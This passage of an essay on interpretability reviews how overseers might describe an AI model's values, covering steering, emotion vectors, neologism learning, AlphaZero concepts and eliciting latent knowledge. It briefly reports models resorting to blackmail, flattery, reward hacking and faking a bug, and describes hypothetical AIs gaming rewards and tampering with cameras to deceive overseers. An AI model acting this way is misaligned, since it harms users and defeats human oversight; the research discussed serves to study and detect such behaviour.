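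A feature like that may reflect some other difference between the two sets of answers. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward reasoning also tended to be longer. A feature that is more active on it may therefore respond to complete solutions, whether or not the reasoning is good. If so, an overseer who labelled the feature "good reasoning" would overestimate what it detects.

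### From a correlated feature to a value

A feature with an accurate label may still not be a value. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use. Similarly, an electricity meter can show when a family is cooking, but changing the reading wouldn't affect the cooking.

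To find out whether a direction affects the model's choices, researchers change the activity and watch what happens. *Steering* adds some amount $\alpha$ of the direction, and *ablation* removes whatever amount is already there:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the two-dimensional example, ablation changes $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 1) - 3 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, -0.8)$, which scores 0 on the probe. If steering makes the assistant hold messages it would otherwise have announced, the direction can produce that choice. If ablation makes it announce messages it would have held, the choice depended on the direction. Researchers also need to try changes of the same size in other directions, since any large disturbance might change what the assistant does.

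These tests leave some doubt about what the direction represents. Strengthening either "the resident is asleep" or "someone will complain" could make the assistant hold a parcel notice. To tell them apart, the engineer needs a case where they would lead to different actions, such as a gas leak. Because a value is a disposition that applies across many situations, she would also have to repeat the test in several of them.

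*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how a second task can change the interpretation of a direction inside a model. The researchers asked for judgements of 175 statements about values, first as a choice between supporting and opposing each statement and then as a rating from 0 to 9. They found one direction that correlated more and more closely with the decision in later layers. Moving the activity along this direction also changed the model's judgements of a text's emotional tone, so the direction seems to represent something like approval in general, rather than the model's values specifically. It is closer to a thin concept such as "good" than to any particular value, and an overseer could use it to learn whether the model approves of something but not why.

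Other researchers have looked for Schwartz's values in individual neurons. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes values that a model expresses by itself from those it expresses when prompted to, and identifies some neurons specific to each case and others common to both. One neuron's label mentions "compassion, justice, love, and caring actions", as one would expect. Another's is about natural resources, land and large-scale measurements. Either that label is poor, or the neuron contributes to a value in some way that people wouldn't recognise.

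### Emotion concepts and preferences

The most detailed evidence that human-labelled directions affect a model's preferences comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who feels that emotion. To find a direction for each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral texts.

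The resulting emotion vectors responded to the meaning of a message as well as to its words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number giving the dose differed between messages. The vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

To measure preferences, the team asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, presented in both orders. They converted the choices to Elo scores, which were first used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with that activity's score. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

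They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation ($r = 0.85$), so the vectors seem to influence these choices.

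Steering the words that describe an activity might also change how the model interprets the activity. If steering with "hostile" makes formatting a table seem like part of a nasty scheme, the model may rate it lower even though its preferences haven't changed. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this possibility separately. The choices were also hypothetical, like those other researchers used to calculate utilities. However, Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also affect how often the model resorts to blackmail, flattery and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

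The names of the vectors could mislead an overseer. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable patterns of brain activity, whereas the vectors are consistent and discrete. Emotions in living things also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no equivalent change in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. They found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is currently relevant to the text, and do not by themselves track any one character's state. So high activity in the "desperate" vector may help predict the next few sentences, but it doesn't show that Claude has been desperate since the conversation began.

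The study began with a list of human words, so it could not have found any unnamed influence on preferences. The team says similar methods would extract many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness, which do not readily apply to a language model.

### A map without named dimensions

One alternative is to let a network learn its own dimensions of value and leave them unnamed. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called UniVaR. The researchers want to know which internal factors determine a model's values, but they learn the representation from the model's answers because the internals of commercial models are not public and nobody knows how to locate those factors among billions of parameters.

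The researchers began with 87 values from surveys and psychological theories, and wrote 4,296 questions about them with a language model's help. They paraphrased the questions, translated them into 25 languages, collected about a million question-and-answer pairs from language models, and translated everything back into English. They assumed that each combination of model and language has its own values, so they trained a network to place two sets of answers close together if both came from the same model in the same language, and far apart otherwise.

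The test was to identify which of 127 combinations had produced an answer. UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best existing method of representing text and 0.8% for chance. On questions that had little to do with values, such as requests for code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%. This suggests it relies mostly on the answers' content and only a little on their style.

But UniVaR is trained only to tell the combinations apart. If every model in the sample strongly favoured the same thing, that preference would not help to distinguish them, so nothing in the training would lead UniVaR to represent it. An overseer worried about a fault common to all current chatbots would need another tool.

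The unnamed dimensions also don't remove human concepts from the method, since all the questions came from human values. Interpreting the map requires human concepts too, because a point's position shows only which answers resemble each other, and people have to read the answers to find out what the resemblance means. For example, ChatGPT's answers in English and in Chinese were far apart, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain the distance using a question about vaccination, to which the English answer emphasised free choice and the Chinese answer social responsibility.

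### What a model can put into words

A model's own vocabulary offers another way to read its activity. Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how the activity at one layer affects the words a model is likely to produce now or later. For layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ would change the activity in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Averaging it over 1,000 passages makes it reflect the model's general tendency to produce particular words and depend less on any one passage. Applying $J_\ell$ to some activity, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token, gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the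 list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call activity *verbalizable* if it is a combination of a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. Verbalizable activity never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Yet when the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

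They tested how much the verbalizable part matters with 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. For each step, they found a probe without using the lens and split it into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping the verbalizable part for that of another concept changed the answer to the one matching the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the verbalizable part.

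The team also tested whether concepts with ethical names can improve behaviour. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reflect on ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to, but never trained it to behave better during the task itself. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then faked one. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after this training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more prominent in the lens. Ablating 176 related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

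A second test used role-play with hidden instructions to deceive users. Training reduced the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating the named concepts raised it to 0.23. Some of the improvement remained after ablation, which also made the original model more deceptive, so the named concepts explain less of the improvement here than in the first test. Both tests concern principles that the developers taught in words, so they provide little evidence about values that a model acquires by accident, such as avoiding complaints.

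A word can appear in the readout without matching the rest of the model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became more prominent in the lens readout. A separate probe for Python code, with the verbalizable part removed, hardly responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. Similarly, an assistant instructed to be considerate might have "considerate" in its readout while the rest of its processing of the message is unchanged.

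### What happens without words

Most of a model's activity is outside the verbalizable part, but people can describe some of what the model isn't ready to say, so this activity is not necessarily alien. At most about 15% of sparse-autoencoder features belonged to the verbalizable part, after Gurnee and colleagues excluded those that simply cause the next word. Many of the others handle punctuation, grammar and layout. One responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. People can describe that feature quite precisely, even though the lens returns unrelated words for it.

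The more serious concern is that a model can make decisions without the verbalizable part. When Claude is given a passage in Spanish and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, it normally names Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the verbalizable part, Claude named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Similarly, removing the ten most active word directions at each token ruined the model's ability to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected how well it judged whether a text was positive or negative.

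A simple evaluative judgement may therefore not need the verbalizable part. The night-time assistant decides what to do with parcel notices thousands of times, so the decision could become automatic. Its readout on an ordinary night might then contain nothing about complaints, even if the assistant has learned to avoid them. One reason Gurnee and colleagues give for not relying on the lens alone is that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it no longer needs the verbalizable part.

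### The features that researchers report

Published examples of features are usually easy to understand, partly because researchers select them for that. *SAFER* keeps only features with the maximum relevance score of 5. The study of emotions began with 171 familiar words, and the method that Movva and colleagues used on preference data discards features whose descriptions don't predict their activity. Such selection is sensible for someone who needs a usable tool, but it means the published examples reveal little about how many features are hard to understand, or what those features do.

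Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of the top words at some positions and layers. They have not counted these cases systematically, and they don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept with no single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise.

Some of the difficulty comes from the tool. The lens shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", because the whole word isn't a single token. A second version, built from passages in which one of about 12,700 common words would naturally come next, shows "blackmail" in full. A third version uses another model trained to propose whole phrases. As Claude read an email from an executive it could blackmail, this version produced "personal leverage over him" at an ordinary word in the sign-off. Better tools can make some unreadable activity readable, though all three versions express the result in human language.

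The best reply to the worry about selection is that the readable features, even if few, may account for most of the model's behavior. The experiment with 90 questions supports this, since a small part of each probe had most of the effect on the answer. The model's structure also gives some support, because in the middle layers the next processing step amplifies word directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. If a model's deliberate choices depend on a small set of concepts that many other parts of the network use, an overseer could learn a lot from that set without understanding the rest.

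However, the researchers also chose the tasks, and their questions depended on things people can name, such as countries and animals, because otherwise nobody could have known which intermediate step to look for. The reply is therefore strong for reasoning that uses familiar concepts, but much weaker for a disposition that uses a machine-specific concept, because researchers would not know which word to swap or what change in behaviour to expect.

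Even a familiar word may represent something broader than its usual meaning. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, its readout contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After several more animals, the readout contained animal words that had not yet appeared. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a way of representing the whole category. A group of words could also represent a category that people have never named. An overseer would then see several familiar words and might not realise that together they represented a single unfamiliar concept.

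## Can new words make machine concepts usable by people?

If a model uses a concept that people have never named, an overseer could invent a word for it, called a *neologism*. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who illustrate machine-specific concepts with AlphaGo's 37th move, think people will need many such words to understand AI.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. They expect differences even where both seem to have the same concept, as with the "sentiment neuron". On this view, understanding a model is a communication problem. People need to tell the model what they mean and find out what it distinguishes, and existing words may be inadequate for both.

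In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk given before the position paper, Kim (2023) compares this to explaining the Korean word *jeong*. The word means an affection stronger than liking and weaker than love, which is never romantic and only grows with time. To explain it fully, she would have to teach the listener a lot about Korean culture. She expects a wider gap between people and machines, which don't have families.

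A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete account of a network's calculations is too specific in the same way as the word for the chairs. A remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too broad to help anyone control or trust the program. They want words between these extremes, which people can reuse in many situations and combine with other words.

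The three researchers accept that people may already be able to describe any concept in a long enough sentence, but they argue that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it leaves open whether they let people express anything they couldn't have said before.

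The premise that machines have concepts people lack needs evidence. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. Accuracy may also drop because the network discards information it no longer needs once it has nearly chosen a move.

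### Training a word and asking what it means

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, teach a model a new word by changing only the embedding of that word:

1. They add a token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
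2. They take ordinary questions and add a request, "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. Each question comes with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. They adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of answer.
4. They ask the model what the word means.

If $E_c$ is the new embedding, $x$ a question containing the word, $y^+$ the answer that shows the concept and $y^-$ the ordinary answer, the third step is

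$$\min_{E_c} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{+}, y^{-})\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y^+$ becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to $y^-$. Since the rest of the model stays the same, the model's behaviour doesn't change when the word is absent.

The fourth step, which the researchers call *self-verbalization*, worked better than they expected. Using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, they had trained one word on intentionally incorrect answers, with no descriptions of the word in the training data. Yet when they asked what such answers were like, the model's response was that they showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

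Because a model can also make up a definition, the researchers used *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's definition and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. To get a fuller definition, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction. They also tested single words that Gemma offered as synonyms.

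Each method was measured by how much of the gap it closed between the scores of Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples. For flattery, ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples scored 8.5, so a method that raised the score to 8.5 would close 100% of the gap.

| Concept | Ordinary answers | Training examples | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
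| Flattery (out of 10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect answers (out of 10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Short answers (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The new words controlled the model well except when the aim was a longer answer. The definitions usually did about as well as the words, but not for the habit of saying "like". Gemma had clearly learned the habit but could hardly describe it. The researchers suspect that even the 32% came from Gemma using "like" often in its replies to the 12 questions, which the stronger model detected.

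A definition can pass plug-in evaluation and still be wrong, because the evaluation checks one behaviour that the researchers chose in advance, and many different instructions can produce that behaviour. The definition for incorrect answers describes a randomly chosen word, a string of characters, misspellings or incomplete sentences. Such replies are certainly not correct, so the definition scores 127%. But someone who learned the word from this definition would expect gibberish, and would not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as an example.

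### Synonyms that only models recognise

In an early, informal experiment, the same team trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" after questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma's main instructions were "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that they had not trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

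Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on a model. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. These words matter to an overseer because a description written entirely in English can still affect a model in ways no English speaker would predict.

Some of the synonyms may simply reflect the word each embedding started from. The embeddings for flattery and for "like" both started as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect on its use of "like". This suggests they are remnants of the starting word. Similarly, the word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". "Accurate" was supposed to be a neutral starting word,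 but asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap by itself. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, though a very short answer does lack most of what a reader would expect. The effect may also be less general than it seems, because both models come from Google.

### Controlling a model with a word nobody understands

People already have most of the concepts in these experiments. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested whether new words for such concepts work better than ordinary instructions. They trained two words on a different model, Mistral 7B. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain English instruction. The word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the English instruction. Using both new words together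 closed only 23.4% of the gap for answers suited to schoolchildren, which makes it less likely that people could combine new words freely.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations when they trained several words together. One of these words is the closest they came to a machine-specific concept. It stood for answers that a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People can state this definition, but they can't reliably identify such answers by reading them. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person could therefore use the word to get these answers without being able to recognise them.

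The position paper describes an early attempt to create a word for something a model values. Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

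The researchers learned from this that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. But they learned it by reading the answers, which they described in ordinary words, calling the good ones effusive. The new word helped produce examples, and English was enough to describe what the examples had in common. The scores also come from asking Gemma to judge answers, and those judgments may not match what it favours during a task.

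In all these experiments, only the model had to learn the word. For an overseer and a model to share a word, each would need to be able to use it and understand it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly meets this need by training the model to produce the new word as well as respond to it. For example, the training includes requests to name the distinctive behaviour in a record of a model's actions, and the new word is the right answer when the behaviour shows a certain undesirable trait. An overseer could ask a model trained this way whether a new record shows the trait, and compare its answer with her own.

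### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that *people* can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They didn't start from any human label. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in its internal activity that was at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation as in the ones it rejected:

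$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. They chose a direction that meets this condition and involves as few of the network's units as possible.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer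 than 18 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave the players a name or a description of any concept.

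| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts give at least 0.3 if we treat each concept as one observation. With the larger error, the improvement would still be unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence for it would be weaker.

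In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defence. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen, and later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a bishop and knight as six, so they rarely make this trade without an immediate gain, but AlphaZero made it for a long-term advantage. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

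The study is small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, though top players already do this routinely. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy improved much less. They had no such control group for the grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

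It is also unclear how foreign the concepts were. One player called an idea "not natural", but the players could discuss the moves in terms of weaknesses, space and piece placement. The researchers say that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that go against human principles. They found these combinations hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, although examples were enough for the study.

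### What carries over to values

Kim gives several reasons for starting with chess. Games have a winner, ratings show who the best players are, and a teacher can quiz players on new positions. Grandmasters also want to win, which is what AlphaZero's training rewarded. A player who doubts the queen sacrifice can play on from that position and discover that White is better.

The night-time assistant's decisions have no final result of this kind. Suppose it holds certain messages for a reason nobody can identify. It may have detected something important that people miss, or learned a harmful habit from its raters. The family could learn to recognise the pattern and still not know which explanation is right, because they and the assistant may have different goals.

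Part of the method still carries over. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they chose AlphaZero's move, and we could similarly measure how often people correctly predict the assistant's decisions to see whether they have learned the concept. In chess, AlphaZero's strength is also a reason to think its concepts are worth adopting. But with values, an overseer could learn to predict perfectly that the assistant will stay silent during a gas leak, which would be a reason to change the assistant.

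The filters are also harder to justify for values. Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games helps identify which concepts are new, but a language model learned from human writing, so there is no equally clean comparison. Discarding concepts that are hard to teach makes sense for someone who wants to improve at chess, but an overseer needs to know about a dangerous disposition even if the concept for it is hard to learn. An audience member at Kim's talk similarly worried that the concepts people had not learned might include ones that matter for safety. Kim replied that people will never learn all of a machine's concepts and that some may be beyond human intelligence, so researchers have to choose which ones to study.

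### A test for a value neologism

Suppose an engineer finds a feature that influences whether the night-time assistant holds a message, and neither she nor an automatic label can describe it well. She calls it "velm". She could test whether the word is useful to people as follows:

1. She shows volunteers 40 past nights, with the assistant's decision on each, and marks the nights on which the feature was strong as velm. She doesn't define the word.
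2. She gives them 40 new nights without marks. They say which are velm and predict whether the assistant held the message or announced it.
3. She compares their answers with the feature's activity and with what the assistant did.

She should choose new nights on which it held exactly half of the messages. Otherwise, volunteers could do well by always predicting the more common decision. With an even split, someone who guesses will get about 20 right, and rarely fewer than 14 or more than 26. The new nights should also include a gas alarm, where "considerate" and "avoids complaints" lead to different predictions, and some decisions about the lights and doors, which the examples didn't cover.

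She would also need three comparison groups of volunteers. One group sees the same nights and decisions without the word. Another gets the best English description that anyone can write after studying the examples. A third sees the word attached to nights at random, which shows how much people improve through practice alone. If the volunteers who learned "velm" properly get 33 right on average and every other group gets about 25, the word would have helped them predict decisions better than the English description did. If the group with the English description also gets 33, "velm" may be a handy abbreviation, but the overseer doesn't need a new concept.

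The volunteers might still be predicting well from some other pattern in the examples. To check this, the engineer could ask them which decisions would change if the assistant lost its sensitivity to velm. She could then ablate the feature and run the same nights again. If the decisions that change are mostly the ones the volunteers named, they have probably learned how the feature affects the assistant's choices.

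A new word also has to keep its meaning in ordinary use. Another questioner at Kim's talk pointed out that people misuse even established technical terms, such as the p-value in statistics, and asked how new words could avoid drifting towards simpler meanings. Kim said she had no answer. The engineer could at least measure the drift by testing the volunteers again after a month, and by having them teach "velm" to newcomers using their own examples. If the newcomers use it to mean "quiet", the word no longer conveys the original concept.

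Even volunteers who pass every part of the test may not see any point in grouping those nights together, much as an outsider can learn where people apply a thick concept without sharing their concerns. They could warn the family what the assistant will do but might be unable to explain why anyone should want it to do that. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the volunteers may have needed more examples, the feature may combine several concepts, or people may be unable to learn the concept.

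## What does an overseer gain and lose when the description becomes less human?

Williams thought the absolute conception would serve many human purposes badly, even if someone could produce it. To understand or carry on their own activities, people need concepts that grew out of their own practices, culture and history.

His remark is about people trying to understand themselves, but an overseer is trying to understand something else, so the remark applies unevenly to the four uses of a description. It clearly applies to justification, since the resident who missed the hospital's call is a person asking other people for a reason. It applies partly to correction. Developers mostly tell models what to do in human language, but a penalty on lost options also changes behaviour and doesn't refer to any human practice. It is less clear whether the remark applies to prediction. Astronomers predict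 eclipses without local concepts, but an AI trained on human writing may be more like a neighbour than a planet. The remark may be wrong about checking, because an overseer whose words all assume that the assistant resembles people may miss the ways it doesn't.

### Extending a value to new cases

People who know that a nurse is considerate can guess what she will do on an unusual night by imagining what they would do in her place. Carlsmith accepts that this method becomes less reliable as a system's motivations become more alien. If we knew that a program sorted cat pictures exactly as people do, we could predict more confidently how it would sort any new picture.

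Carlsmith thinks today's models have a head start because they learn from human writing, and so acquire concepts such as honesty before anyone trains them to be honest. Natural selection, by contrast, could not direct people towards the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the system later favours.

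He also argues that extending values to new situations requires what he calls "human-like philosophy". When people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, they compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles, and revise both until the two are consistent. There may be no single correct result, and other beings might make different revisions. People may still want an AI to extend their values as they would, even though they can't fully describe how they do it.

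Manipulation is one of his examples. Suppose the assistant thinks the resident should phone her father. It could tell her that he rang, add that he sounded lonely, or wait to mention it until she is too tired to argue. A more capable system will find ways to influence people that nobody has classified, and people will want it to recognise which of them are manipulative. An agent-general substitute such as "it leaves her options open" is little help in recognising manipulation, because she is equally free to phone or not in all three cases.

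For many dangerous actions, however, Carlsmith thinks that safety requires much less resemblance. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty that leads to the same behaviour in training. This AI may still refuse to lie whenever a lie would be dangerous. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in ordinary life.

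Carlsmith's argument depends on how the system uses the concept. A program can sort cat pictures with a roughly accurate concept of a cat, but it needs a better one to draw the most cat-like picture possible, because searching for an extreme exploits any flaw in the concept. Similarly, a system that rejects dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest can work with a less accurate concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Carlsmith concedes that a system pursuing an ambitious goal might still find a harmful plan that technically involves no lie. That problem would remain even if the system's concept of honesty were fully human.

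Schmonesty can therefore be safe without being easy to describe. An overseer who calls the system honest won't know where it departs from honesty, but she can test how it behaves. If it rejects the dangerous option in all of 3,000 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of cases of that kind. She can calculate this without sharing the system's concept. But the calculation covers only cases like those she tested, and a shared concept is most useful in other cases.

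### When people have no concept for the options

Human concepts are much less useful if a system has options that people can't imagine. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this by supposing that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and that the humans faithfully follow the ants' instructions. The ants think about bridges, food and predators, but the humans have options that don't fit those concepts. Conitzer describes the results in seven short memoirs by imaginary human helpers.

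In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ant colonies to kill them. An ant could have described these humans as "killers of anteaters" and been right every time, but it would not have expected the farms from that description.

Restricting the humans to actions that ants can recognise creates a different problem. When a fungus spreads through the colonies, the humans lead infected ants away but are not allowed to develop a drug, and many colonies collapse. In another memoir, the humans can do anything except change the ants' hills and surroundings, which are sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, but the ants can never leave Earth, though they might have liked to.

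In the last memoir, a council of humans works out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. Conitzer suggests that the council might maximise something like the ants' pleasure minus their pain. This standard would apply to many creatures besides ants, but it would mostly reflect the council's opinion of what is good for them, and the ants could not check whether the council had applied it correctly. A more general description may therefore fit the available options better but give the overseer less control.

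Unlike ants, people already have concepts such as "option" and "probability", and they can teach one another new ones. Conitzer doubts that even with enough study and help, people could follow everything a superintelligent AI understood. He points out that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also accepts that much alignment research concerns more modest systems, to which the ant analogy doesn't apply.

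The night-time assistant is one of those modest systems, because it can act only through messages, lights and doors. But a small version of the anteater farm could arise without a large gap in intelligence. If the maker rewards the assistant for waking the resident in real emergencies, it could learn to unlock the front door at night and wait for a burglar. Everyone has the concepts needed to understand this plan, but no one would expect it from the description "it protects her from emergencies."

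### Getting a model to report what it knows

An overseer might hope to avoid such surprises by asking the system what is happening. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why answers in ordinary human words could still mislead her. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence that people would approve of based on the predicted picture. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone.

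To predict that picture correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its model. The developers therefore train an additional part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* converts the AI's model into human terms. If the AI represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that position is inside the vault.
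- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

Let $z$ be the AI's internal state and $o$ everything that people can observe. The translator's answer is a function $T(z)$ and the simulator's is a function $H(o)$. On every training case $i$,

$$T(z_i) = H(o_i)$$

so the training answers can't distinguish the two reporters. They differ only in cases where appearances would fool a person, and the developers had to leave those cases out because nobody could label them correctly. If a few mistaken labels do get in, they favour the simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes.

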